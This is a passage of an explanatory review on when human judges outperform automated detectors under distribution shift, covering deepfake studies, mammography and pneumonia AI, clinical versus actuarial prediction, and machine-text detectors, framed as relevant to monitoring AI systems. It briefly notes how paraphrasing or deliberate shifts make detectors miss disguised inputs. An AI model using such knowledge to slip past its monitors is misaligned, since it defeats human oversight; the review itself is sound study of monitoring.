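# When human judges beat automated detectors on unfamiliar data, and what this means for monitoring AI systems

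## What is distribution shift, and how are detectors and people compared?

An automated detector is a program that separates bad cases from innocent ones, such as fake videos from real ones or mammograms with a tumour from those without. Developers usually fit it to examples with known answers, and it then tends to do well on new cases that resemble those examples. On unfamiliar cases its accuracy often falls, sometimes to no better than guessing. People doing the same task sometimes stay accurate where the program doesn't, but not always. Whether they do affects how much work to leave to machines in content moderation, in medicine and, more recently, in the monitoring of AI systems, where a person or program (the monitor) checks a system's outputs, actions or internal states for signs of harm.

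In early 2025 a US judge sent researchers at Northwestern University a video of himself chopping wood and asked them for a deepfake, a synthetic or altered recording that passes for real. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) describes how the researchers swapped in the faces of two volunteers and AI detectors misclassified the fakes. The camera had moved and zoomed a good deal, the judge's face was small in the picture, and the swinging axe partly hid it in some frames. Human viewers found the fakes hard too. Researchers train such detectors on collections like the database of 1.5 million manipulated images presented in *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019). The people in these collections are mostly well lit and facing the camera. When the Northwestern group had volunteers film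 themselves at home on their phones, the average detector did little better than chance on the footage.

Distribution shift is the difference between the data developers used to train or validate a detector and the data it processes in use. Cases that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and those that don't are called out-of-distribution.

### From examples to a verdict

A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled examples of one task. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one that is almost as simple as possible in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They added a single layer to RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn its internal representation of a text into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text. During training, an algorithm compares this score with the true answer for each example and adjusts the model's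 parameters to reduce the error, penalising confident mistakes most heavily. To classify texts, someone must then choose a threshold for the score. Many researchers flag everything above 0.5. Others set the threshold at the score that only 1% of human-written texts exceed.

In training, a model can learn any feature that separates the examples, even if it has little to do with what the developers care about. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained an image network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It classified 99.95% of in-distribution drawings correctly, compared with 88% for people. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 91%.

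A general-purpose model is a large language or multimodal model that judges cases by following instructions, without training for the task. Because it wasn't trained on a narrow set of task examples, it is harder to say which cases are out-of-distribution for it.

### What can change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input (such as a video, text, or scan) and Y is its true label. This definition is broad, so it helps to ask which part of the distribution has changed.

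*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the standard definition of covariate shift, in which P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(Y|X), the chance that a given input is bad, stays the same. Using a different camera can be enough to cause it. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial cancer detector over 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, the detector flagged 23.5% of the images from the Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from the Philips one, although radiologists had found cancer at about the same rate on both. On the Philips images, it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that the radiologists had caught.

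The prevalence, meaning the share of all cases that are bad, can also change while bad and innocent cases each look the same as before. Postiglione's group tested detectors on sets of 500 fake and 500 real videos, but hardly any newsroom or court receives fakes at that rate. Once somebody has noticed the change, the damage is limited, because anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem.

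A change in what the label means, which statisticians call concept shift, is harder to repair. A common example, in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), is a new loan policy under which an applicant with the same income and debts counts as a good risk one month and a bad one the next. The same problem arises for a social network's harassment filter when the network rewrites its harassment rule. In both cases, some of the old examples now have the wrong labels, and moving the threshold won't correct them.

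In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a Google mammography detector ran silently alongside the radiologists of two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The detector's thresholds were based on images from around 2016. By the time of the trial, newer machines had come into use and the radiologists had become more selective about whom they recalled. The share of women with cancer differed even between the earlier and later weeks of the trial.

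Some shifts are unintended, but others happen because someone is adapting to the detector. In *MAGE* (2023), a large test collection for detectors of machine-written text, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 (a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) on new datasets with texts by a language model absent from its training data. When the test also included paraphrased texts, the figure dropped to 0.75. Deliberate shifts are harder to predict. This month's mammograms are a fair guide to next month's, but this month's disguised texts are a poor one, because whoever disguises them can try something else as soon as the detector catches up. It can be hard to tell whether a shift is deliberate. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors missed many more fake voices when music played in the background, and a forger might add music to cover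 flaws or simply because online clips tend to have it.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Medical papers call the true positive rate sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it recall. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. A change in prevalence alone changes precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, but not the true or false positive rate.

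Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 bad ones, and it flags 90 of them. There are also 99,900 innocent ones, and it flags 999 of those. So 90 flags out of 1,089 are right, a precision of about 8%. In general, with prevalence π, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR:

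precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

On a test set in which half the cases are bad, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. When only 1 case in 1,000 is bad, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Accuracy is a poor measure when bad cases are this rare, since a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

When few cases are positive, most of the cases that human judges flag can also be false alarms. Kelly and colleagues studied older images from a group of women, 1.7% of whom turned out to have cancer. By their figures, roughly one in seven of the women whom the detector flagged had cancer, and the proportion was about the same among those flagged by the first radiologist to read each scan.

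AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random innocent one. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and many papers call the area AUC. *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses AUROC because it depends neither on a threshold nor on the balance of good and bad cases. This makes it useful for comparing detectors but risky for deciding whether one still works, because a detector in use has a threshold.

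Suppose a detector scores innocent cases around 30 and bad ones around 60, each group in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator flags everything above 53. The false positive rate is then about 1%, the true positive rate 76% and the AUROC 0.98. Now a new camera adds 10 points to every score. The order of the cases doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.98. But at the old threshold, the true positive rate rises to 96% and the false positive rate to nearly 10%, so someone has to review nine times as many false alarms.

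Something similar happened in London, where the detector's AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new mammograms. At the initial threshold, however, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues reviewed and raised the thresholds after about two weeks, and the detector flagged 6.7% and 10% over the following weeks.

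Scores can also shift the other way, so that machine-written text falls below the threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports a text detector with an AUROC of 0.908 on an unfamiliar kind of text that caught only 48% of the machine-written samples at the default threshold of 0.5. Fixing this kind of failure can take little data. In the *MAGE* experiments, resetting the threshold with 0.1% of the data from the new domain notably improved the verdicts. If the AUROC itself has collapsed, changing the threshold will not restore the ranking. So when a person outperforms a detector whose threshold has not been reset for the new data, the person's advantage may come only from the poorly set threshold.

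A detector is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are bad. Shen and colleagues trained their detector on nine kinds of text and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the unfamiliar one. The average AUROC was high, at 0.934, but the detector was badly overconfident. Of its scores, 99.4% lay within 0.05 of either 0 or 1, and only 69% of those near-certain verdicts were right. It gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a near-certain score for machine authorship. Such overconfidence is a problem for deferral, in which the machine hands some cases to a person. The obvious rule is to hand over the cases on which the machine is unsure, but that would miss most of this detector's mistakes because it was hardly ever unsure.

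### Checks for a fair comparison

Comparisons between detectors and people depend on who the human judges were. In 2015 researchers announced that a model had beaten the human error rate of 5.1% at image classification. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), that number came from one person, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. Leaving out the dog categories alone lowers the best human labeller's error rate to below 1.3%. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging AI tests, therefore asks whether a human score comes from average people or experts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also asks how many people judged each item and whether the researchers averaged their scores or took a majority vote.

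A group's combined vote usually beats its typical member, so a fair comparison pools the detectors whenever it pools the people. On the standard deepfake benchmark in the Northwestern study, individual people outperformed individual detectors by 13 percentage points, while pooled people outperformed pooled detectors by only 2.

The age of the detector matters as much. One video detector that Chandra and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.96 on the test sets of its original publication and 0.63 on fakes that circulated in 2024. After they retrained it on part of the new material, it reached 0.82 on the rest. On images from the same collection, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised a simple method's score from 63% to 81%. People can be compared with an old detector, to see how it performs when the data first changes, or with a retrained one, to see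 what a well-maintained system could do some time later, once the new data is no longer out-of-distribution for it. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they can have different winners.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same questions about the same pictures. Thirteen models did better than people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only 6 did better than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Few publications report enough detail for readers to check how test conditions affected a comparison. Of 101 benchmark reports that the group audited, about half gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants. Funke and colleagues also found that a published gap between human and machine object recognition disappeared once they made the conditions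 more equal.

Equalizing the evidence, though, can remove information that people use outside the laboratory. *DF26* (2026), a deepfake collection, cut every clip in its human study to five seconds and removed the sound, so that viewers had the same amount to go on each time. This keeps the comparison controlled, but it prevents viewers from checking whether the voice fits the lips. A fact-checker with a suspicious clip would also look for the original. A test under equal conditions measures perception, but an employer choosing between people and detectors may care more about a test in which each side works as it normally would.

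Last, the comparison depends on how researchers decide which cases are truly bad. Sometimes they use detectors to help decide. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace the source of a recording, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. As they acknowledge, this probably inflates the commercial audio detectors' scores. They also inferred their benchmark for human experts, at least 90% accuracy, from how seldom their own labellers disagreed, not from a test, and people can agree and be wrong. The mammography trial shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and found that the detector had caught 54% of the cancers and the first human reader 44%. The detector's figure was 91% when they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, but human readers had made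 the decisions at that screening, so this narrower standard leaves out every cancer they missed. For a question such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, there is no later diagnosis to check against, and researchers often treat other people's ratings as the truth.

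## Why might people stay accurate where a trained detector fails?

A person may outperform a detector on unfamiliar data because the detector learned the wrong thing in training, because the person has knowledge the detector lacks, or because human perception copes better with changes in the data. Each of these explanations predicts a human advantage in different circumstances. Another possibility is that people, like detectors, do well only on what they have encountered before, but have encountered more than detectors have.

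### Shortcuts in the training data

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Training does little to prevent it, because using such a feature reduces the training error just as using a real sign of what the detector is meant to find would.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues traced a shortcut in detail in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there was also more liberal.

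An image network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower on each of the original hospitals alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A detector that relied only on signs of pneumonia would have no obvious reason to do better on the combined images than on those from either hospital.

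The researchers then ranked the X-rays only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, without using the images. This gave an AUROC of 0.861. By the study's counts, about 73% of the random pairs behind that figure match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a clear X-ray from the NIH, and ranking Mount Sinai first gets all of these right. In nearly all the other pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the pair is a tie and counts as half correct.

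To use this trick, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. A second network, trained only to do that, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but there were many others. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they checked the images by hand.

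None of this proves that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a clue. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set drew half its patients from each hospital and had 5% pneumonia overall, so only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
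| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the detector did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by roughly ±0.09, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is large in every unbalanced set and almost absent in the balanced one.

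Other work supports this account. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a pneumonia detector to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and its results at outside hospitals improved. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018) describes a similar problem in detecting hip fractures.

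Zech and colleagues didn't test any human readers, so their experiment explains why the detector failed but doesn't show that a doctor would have succeeded. A doctor might have, because radiologists learn what pneumonia is and where to look for it, and presumably wouldn't mistake a metal token for a symptom. If so, people should do better than a detector when a feature that accompanied the label in training stops doing so, though the detector may well do better until then. Testing at a new hospital won't always reveal the problem. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and Zech and colleagues warn that a detector could learn to look for the tube. It might then pass tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients.

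### Broken legs

Sometimes a person knows a decisive fact that the detector never receives. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of his going near zero, while the table still gives 90%.

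Meehl nevertheless sided with the table. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the men his formula marked as likely to violate parole, 51% did. One prison psychiatrist matched that figure and another reached 30%, even though both could answer "uncertain" and the formula couldn't.

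Later reviews also favoured formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, the two were about equally accurate, and clinicians did clearly better in only a small minority. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also cites, the formula did better in 52% of cases and the clinician in 10%.

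One reason clinicians who can spot broken legs don't beat the formula more often is that they also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose that Glotz goes to the movies on 90 of 100 Fridays and has a broken leg on 2 of the other 10. The table, which always predicts that he will go, is right 90 times. An observer who overrules it only for the broken leg is right 92 times. Suppose the observer also overrules it on 10 other Fridays because Glotz looks tired or it is raining, and that these signs don't predict whether he will go. About nine of those changes will be wrong, and the observer's total will fall to about 84. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time when doing so. Meehl advised keeping count of how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different.

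Recht adds a mathematical reason. Suppose the formula and the clinician both receive the same facts x about each person, and q is the share of people with those facts for whom the outcome occurs. If a forecaster gives all of them the same probability p, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. Nobody who uses only those facts can do better on average than a table with the right rates.

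The table's rates come from past cases, though, so its accuracy depends on the kind of distribution shift. Covariate shift leaves the rates correct, but if the rates themselves change, the table is out of date. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. Distribution shift is a harder problem for an image network than for Burgess's formula. Burgess chose his 21 factors himself, and many prisoners shared the same values. Hardly any two X-rays are identical, so a network has to generalise from similar images, and a new X-ray machine can change which images the network treats as similar. The long record of formulas beating clinicians is therefore weaker evidence for image detectors on unfamiliar data than it first appears.

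*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined whether doctors use information that a formula misses when they assess emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers sorted 3,617 patients into seven groups within which simple formulas using those nine facts could not separate high risk from low. Within the groups, the doctors' decisions to admit patients still correlated with who went on to need urgent treatment, return to hospital or die, so the doctors were either using other facts or combining the nine in a more complicated way.

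The doctors' extra knowledge made little difference on average. Adding the doctor's decision to the prediction reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of the serious outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have caught 97% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%, and spared many more people an unnecessary stay. Doctors may reasonably prefer to catch the extra 2% of serious cases, so their lower overall accuracy partly reflects caution.

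*The Value of Context* (2024), a formal model of human and algorithmic evaluators, offers one reason why outside knowledge often adds so little. When many unusual facts might matter but nobody knows which way they point, learning them improves predictions only slightly on average. A broken leg is more informative because everyone knows it makes a trip to the movies less likely. People should therefore beat a detector if they override it only when they have a strong fact that it lacks and know what that fact implies. A fact-checker who finds the original of a doctored video has such a fact, but someone who merely feels that a face looks odd may not.

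### Seeing through distortion

The third explanation is perceptual. People can recognise a cat in a blurred photograph or a line drawing, and for years image networks were much worse at this. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, relied heavily on texture when trained on a standard photograph collection. Training them to rely more on shape made them more robust. The group's 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, reported that networks had partly caught up with people.

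Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the human answers from that 2021 benchmark to ask which networks make the same mistakes as people. Participants had sorted pictures into 16 kinds of object, with four people for each type and strength of distortion. The distortions included blur, noise, low contrast and filters that left only fine detail. Earlier comparisons often lumped mild and severe versions together, or matched them by eye. Xu and colleagues instead placed every condition on one scale of human difficulty:

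Δ = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

Each score is ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is a person's accuracy. This transformation spreads out accuracies close to 100%, where most results for clear pictures lie. A statistical model then sorted the conditions into four levels, from pictures about as easy as the originals to pictures where people were only guessing.

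In a comparison of 31 networks with people, the networks were usually more accurate on the easiest pictures. People often did better under heavy blur, but when contrast was low or only fine detail remained, increasing the distortion mostly didn't change how people and networks ranked. People's accuracy also varied less than the networks' across types of distortion.

Two judges can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures, so Xu and colleagues used error consistency, which measures how often two judges are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If each judge is right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance. If this actually happens on 84% of pictures, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They also measured whether judges who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

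Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, made the most human-like errors under mild and severe distortion, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Vision transformers, which relate patches from all over an image to one another and depend less on texture, resembled people less than convolutional networks did under mild distortion, but more under severe distortion. A convolutional network that behaves like a person on slightly degraded images may therefore behave quite differently on badly degraded ones.

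The scale measures difficulty for people, so a change that makes a detector fail but barely affects human accuracy counts as mild. The sample also contained no current general-purpose model. Its vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. People also practise recognising objects every day. If perception explains the human advantage, people should outperform detectors when an image is degraded but the evidence remains visible, as with a clumsy face swap in a blurry video. They should have no such advantage when the only evidence is a pixel pattern too faint for anyone to see.

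### People have training data too

A rival view is that human judges also depend on past cases. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made this point in 1952 against doctors who rejected statistics because every patient is unique. Hill replied that if this were true, the doctors' own experience would be useless too, since they choose treatments they have seen work before.

On this view, a case can be out-of-distribution for a detector but ordinary for a person. In an experiment by Funke and colleagues, the people who coped with white outlines had probably seen chalk on a blackboard, while the network had been trained only on black lines. Xu and colleagues point out that people have no fixed training set to compare a new image with, so the study measured difficulty instead. People also have limits, and in 11 of the 65 distorted conditions their accuracy was not significantly better than chance.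 Recht makes a similar point about prediction. If outcomes for new people are completely unlike those in the past, a clinician can't predict them any better than a formula can.

To learn from experience, people also need to find out whether their judgments were right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that people sometimes match algorithms at predicting reoffending and sometimes do worse. They did considerably worse in studies where they didn't learn after each prediction whether it was correct. Real judges rarely get such prompt feedback. In one counter-example from the review, the recommendations of a risk tool called the PSA had a higher error rate than human judges.

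If people stay accurate because of experience, whether they beat a detector should depend on which people and which detector are compared. Experts should stay accurate on cases that resemble their past work, and regular users of AI writing tools should recognise machine-written text better than other readers do. Novices should have no such advantage, and even experts may tire or overlook rare targets. Training a detector on more varied data should reduce the human lead. The hardest result to explain by experience would be people beating a broadly trained detector when both had the same evidence and neither had seen that kind of case before.

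## Do people beat deepfake detectors on unfamiliar kinds of fakes?

Deepfakes are a good test of these explanations because the methods for making them keep changing. A detector trained on one generation of face swaps is soon used on fakes made by other methods, while people judge both from the same lifelong experience of faces. In three studies from 2026, people usually did better than detectors on fakes unlike the detectors' training data. They did much better on face swaps in home videos. On clips from recent video generators, the average person only matched the best detector, and both were wrong more than a third of the time.

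### Home videos and a standard benchmark

Postiglione and colleagues, who made the fakes of the wood-chopping judge, tested far more detectors than earlier studies had. They trained 32 detector designs on each of three collections of videos, which gave them 95 working detectors because one combination failed. They ran these detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, each half real and half fake. One set came from DF40, a standard benchmark based on YouTube videos, and included ten kinds of fake. For the other, 100 volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking from a mug. To make the fakes, the researchers swapped in other faces with a publicly available program that requires no coding.

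The human judges were members of the public recruited online, 100 for each set. Each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale from definitely fake to definitely authentic. On the benchmark, the average person classified 74.3% of the videos correctly, compared with 61.0% for the average detector. On the phone videos, the figures were 78.4% for people and 53.7% for detectors.

The detectors' average on the benchmark combines two groups. The first group of 32 had trained on other videos from DF40, so the benchmark was in-distribution for them. They averaged 71.3%, with the best reaching 93.4%, and 15 of them beat the average person. The second group of 63 had trained on older collections, and only one of them beat the average person. So most of the 13-point human lead on the benchmark comes from the second group.

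The phone videos were unfamiliar to all 95 detectors, and none of them beat the average person. The most accurate scored 63.1%, and the detector that had scored 93.4% on the benchmark fell to 52.0%. Badly set thresholds don't explain this, because the detectors also had lower AUROCs, averaging 0.583 and reaching 0.753 at best, compared with 0.846 for the average person. If anything, the comparison favored the detectors, because the video-by-video results cover only the 779 phone videos on which face-finding software worked.

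The perceptual explanation holds that people cope better than detectors with changes in the image. If so, image quality should affect detectors' accuracy more than people's, and to some extent it did. Detectors did worse on noisier videos in both sets, and their accuracy also varied with colour balance, which had no clear effect on people's accuracy. On the benchmark, both people and detectors were more accurate on larger faces, with human accuracy rising from about 67% on the smallest faces to 87% on the largest. But the 20 properties the researchers measured explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy from video to video.

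Participants who said they knew a lot about deepfakes, or had seen them before, were no more accurate than the others. If experience explains why people do better than detectors, it is probably experience of ordinary faces and movements. This evidence is fairly weak, because it relies on self-reports and each group had only 100 members.

### Pooled votes and confident mistakes

Each video received about six human ratings and 95 detector scores. Postiglione and colleagues combined the ratings into one human verdict and the scores into one machine verdict, giving more weight to judges who had been more accurate on the other videos. They then averaged the two verdicts with equal weight.

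| Share of videos classified correctly | Benchmark | Phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Pooled people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Pooled detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both pools together | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Pooling helps when judges make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Combining the judgments of about six people raised accuracy by more than 14 points on both sets. Combining 95 detectors raised it by 26 points on the benchmark but by only 7 on the phone videos, where many detectors made the same mistake. According to the study's figures, the pooled detectors caught roughly 85% of the fake phone videos but also flagged more than 60% of the real ones.

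The researchers had to know which test videos were fake to calculate the weights, and a newsroom facing a new kind of fake wouldn't know that. With a plain average, pooled people still scored 88.1% on the benchmark, but pooled detectors dropped to 79.6%. The near-tie between the pools on the benchmark therefore depends on knowing which detectors to weight more heavily.

Adding the detectors to the pooled people raised accuracy by 5 points on the benchmark. It made no real difference on the phone videos, where the gap between 92.8% and 92.4% is well within the margin of error. But the combination eliminated confident errors on both sets. The study defines these as scores more than 0.7 away from the truth, such as giving a fake video only a 20% chance of being fake. Individual people made such errors in 19.0% of their judgments on the benchmark and 17.1% on the phone videos, and individual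 detectors made them in 27.9% and 31.7%. For pooled people without the detectors, the rates were 1.9% and 1.0%.

Postiglione and colleagues credit this to people and detectors failing on different videos. No video produced a confident error from both pools, but there were few such errors. On the phone videos, pooled people made eight and pooled detectors made seven. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would share fewer than 0.1 videos on average, so finding no overlap is unsurprising.

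Averaging would also have removed many confident errors even if the machine verdict had always been 50%. The combined score could then be more than 0.7 from the truth only if the human verdict was more than 0.9 from it. The pooled human verdict was never that far off on the benchmark, so averaging it with 50% would have removed every confident error there as well.

People and detectors mostly made confident errors in opposite directions. On the benchmark, 14 of the 19 confident errors in people's pooled judgments were fakes taken for real, as were all eight on the phone videos. The pooled detectors made one confident error on the benchmark and seven on the phone videos, all of them real videos flagged as fake.

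People also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. On a scale where 50% is a guess, their average confidence on the phone videos was 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. The detectors averaged 82% when right and 80% when wrong, so their confidence was almost no help in telling whether a verdict was correct. Overall, the detectors were about 81% confident and 54% accurate, while people were about 87% confident and 78% accurate. However, people's ratings of their own ability before the test were unrelated to their scores.

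### Image against video, or familiar against unfamiliar?

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found that detectors beat people on still images but people beat detectors on videos. They first showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, an image generator. The students correctly identified 67% of the real faces and 31% of the fake ones, for an overall accuracy of 49%. Their average AUROC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An image network classified 97% of the faces correctly, and a simpler detector that looked for unusual frequency patterns classified 79% correctly.

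In a second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos, half of them fake. The students were right 63% of the time and had an average AUROC of 0.67. Two video detectors were right 49% and 39% of the time.

The researchers suggest that people benefit from cues such as motion, which these detectors use less well. But the image detectors also had an easier task, because they faced a fairly familiar kind of fake, while the videos came from an unfamiliar collection. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues chose image detectors that earlier work had shown could find the traces left by generative adversarial networks, the family of generators that includes StyleGAN2. For the videos, they avoided detectors trained on the collection that supplied the test clips, because they wanted to see how existing detectors would handle unseen material. They acknowledge that detectors trained for the task might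 have done better.

Familiarity with the kind of fake seems to explain the detectors' results better than whether the fake is a video or a still image. In the Northwestern experiment, detectors trained on DF40 scored as high as 93% on videos, so video is not inherently hard for them. The results on Chandra and colleagues' online images showed that still images are not always easy for detectors either.

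For people, the kind of fake probably matters more. When Pehlivanoglu and colleagues prepared the fake faces, they discarded those with visible warping, which removed clues a person might notice but not necessarily the statistical patterns a detector can use. The fake videos were mostly face swaps, which can leave visible flaws as the head moves. Difficulty also varies widely among videos. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, people caught 71% of the fakes rated easy and 25% of those rated very difficult.

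The students and the better detector also made very different errors on the videos, which the overall scores don't show. The detector caught 83% of the fakes and the students only 50%, but the detector also flagged 86% of the real videos, so it was calling almost everything fake. The students' lead came entirely from the real videos, 75% of which they accepted. Hardly anyone could use a detector that flags so many real videos, but people who miss half the fakes don't offer much protection either.

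### Fakes with little left to see

*DF26* tested a more recent kind of fake, in which a model generates the whole scene instead of changing a face. Its collection has 271 real clips of people speaking, such as interviews and official statements, and 2,420 fakes from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The generators made each fake from either a written description of a real clip or the clip's first frame.

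The human judges were student volunteers, mostly from technical universities. Over 232 sessions, they caught 52.6% of the fakes and accepted 76.0% of the real clips, an average of 64.3%. The researchers also tested nine detectors, all trained on *FaceForensics++*, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They report each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies the same percentage of fakes and real clips. The best detector, GenD-PE, had an equal error rate of 35.9%, so at that threshold it was right 64.1% of the time, practically the same as the average person.

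The tie makes the detectors look somewhat better than they would be in practice. Finding the equal-error threshold requires labelled examples of the new fakes, and nobody can know beforehand which of the nine detectors will do best. The other eight would have been right between 44% and 59% of the time at their own equal-error thresholds.

The same students also judged clips from CelebDF++, an older style of collection whose face swaps and animated faces are more like the detectors' training data. The students averaged 75.0% accuracy on these clips, compared with 87.7% for the best detector. On the new clips, the students' accuracy was about 11 points lower, while that detector's fell by almost 38 points, to about chance. The students still missed nearly half the fakes among the new clips.

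Those averages combine generators whose fakes were hard for people to detect with others whose fakes were hard for detectors. In the table, an AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more authentic than the real clips.

| Generator | Fakes that people caught | AUROC, lowest to highest of nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 76.5% | 0.14–0.67 |
| Wan 2.6, from text | 75.2% | 0.29–0.88 |
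| Veo 3.1, from text | 47.5% | 0.21–0.77 |
| Wan 2.2, from a first frame | 33.6% | 0.61–0.88 |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 25.2% | 0.61–0.84 |

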